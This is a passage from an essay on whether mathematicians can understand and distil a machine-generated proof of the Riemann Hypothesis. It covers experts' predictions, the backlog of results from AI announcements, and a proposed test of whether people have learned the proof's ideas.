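Several people who know the Riemann proof best expect its ideas to become clear. Alpöge predicts that others will simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, is more cautious, saying the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. None of them argues that people could never understand it.

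The evidence so far is consistent with a proof that nobody has had time to explain. By early December, mathematicians had had it for two weeks. The draft that people called incomprehensible was partly a joke, the code was more than 50 times longer than necessary, and the overall strategy was easy to describe once somebody tried. But none of this shows that the central estimate has a short explanation. The readable accounts are least complete there, and the estimate could depend on thousands of details that no concept unifies, like the chess endgame win with two bishops against a knight.

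Even if people could explain every machine proof, they might never catch up. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in OpenAI's announcement of 6 October, and it published its account of how experts had made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof 13 days later. At 13 days per result, one team would need more than 13 years to explain that one release. Many teams can work at once, but few include someone who invented the techniques they are trying to recognise in a proof. A proof can therefore go unexplained for decades because other proofs seemed more worth the effort.

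To find out whether mathematicians have learned the ideas, someone would have to test them on new problems. Alpöge expects the method to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider class of functions. Number theorists who had studied the guides could attempt parts of that extension without AI and be compared with equally expert colleagues who knew only that the original theorem was true. The test would need problems that no model had already solved in public, which may soon be the hardest condition to meet.
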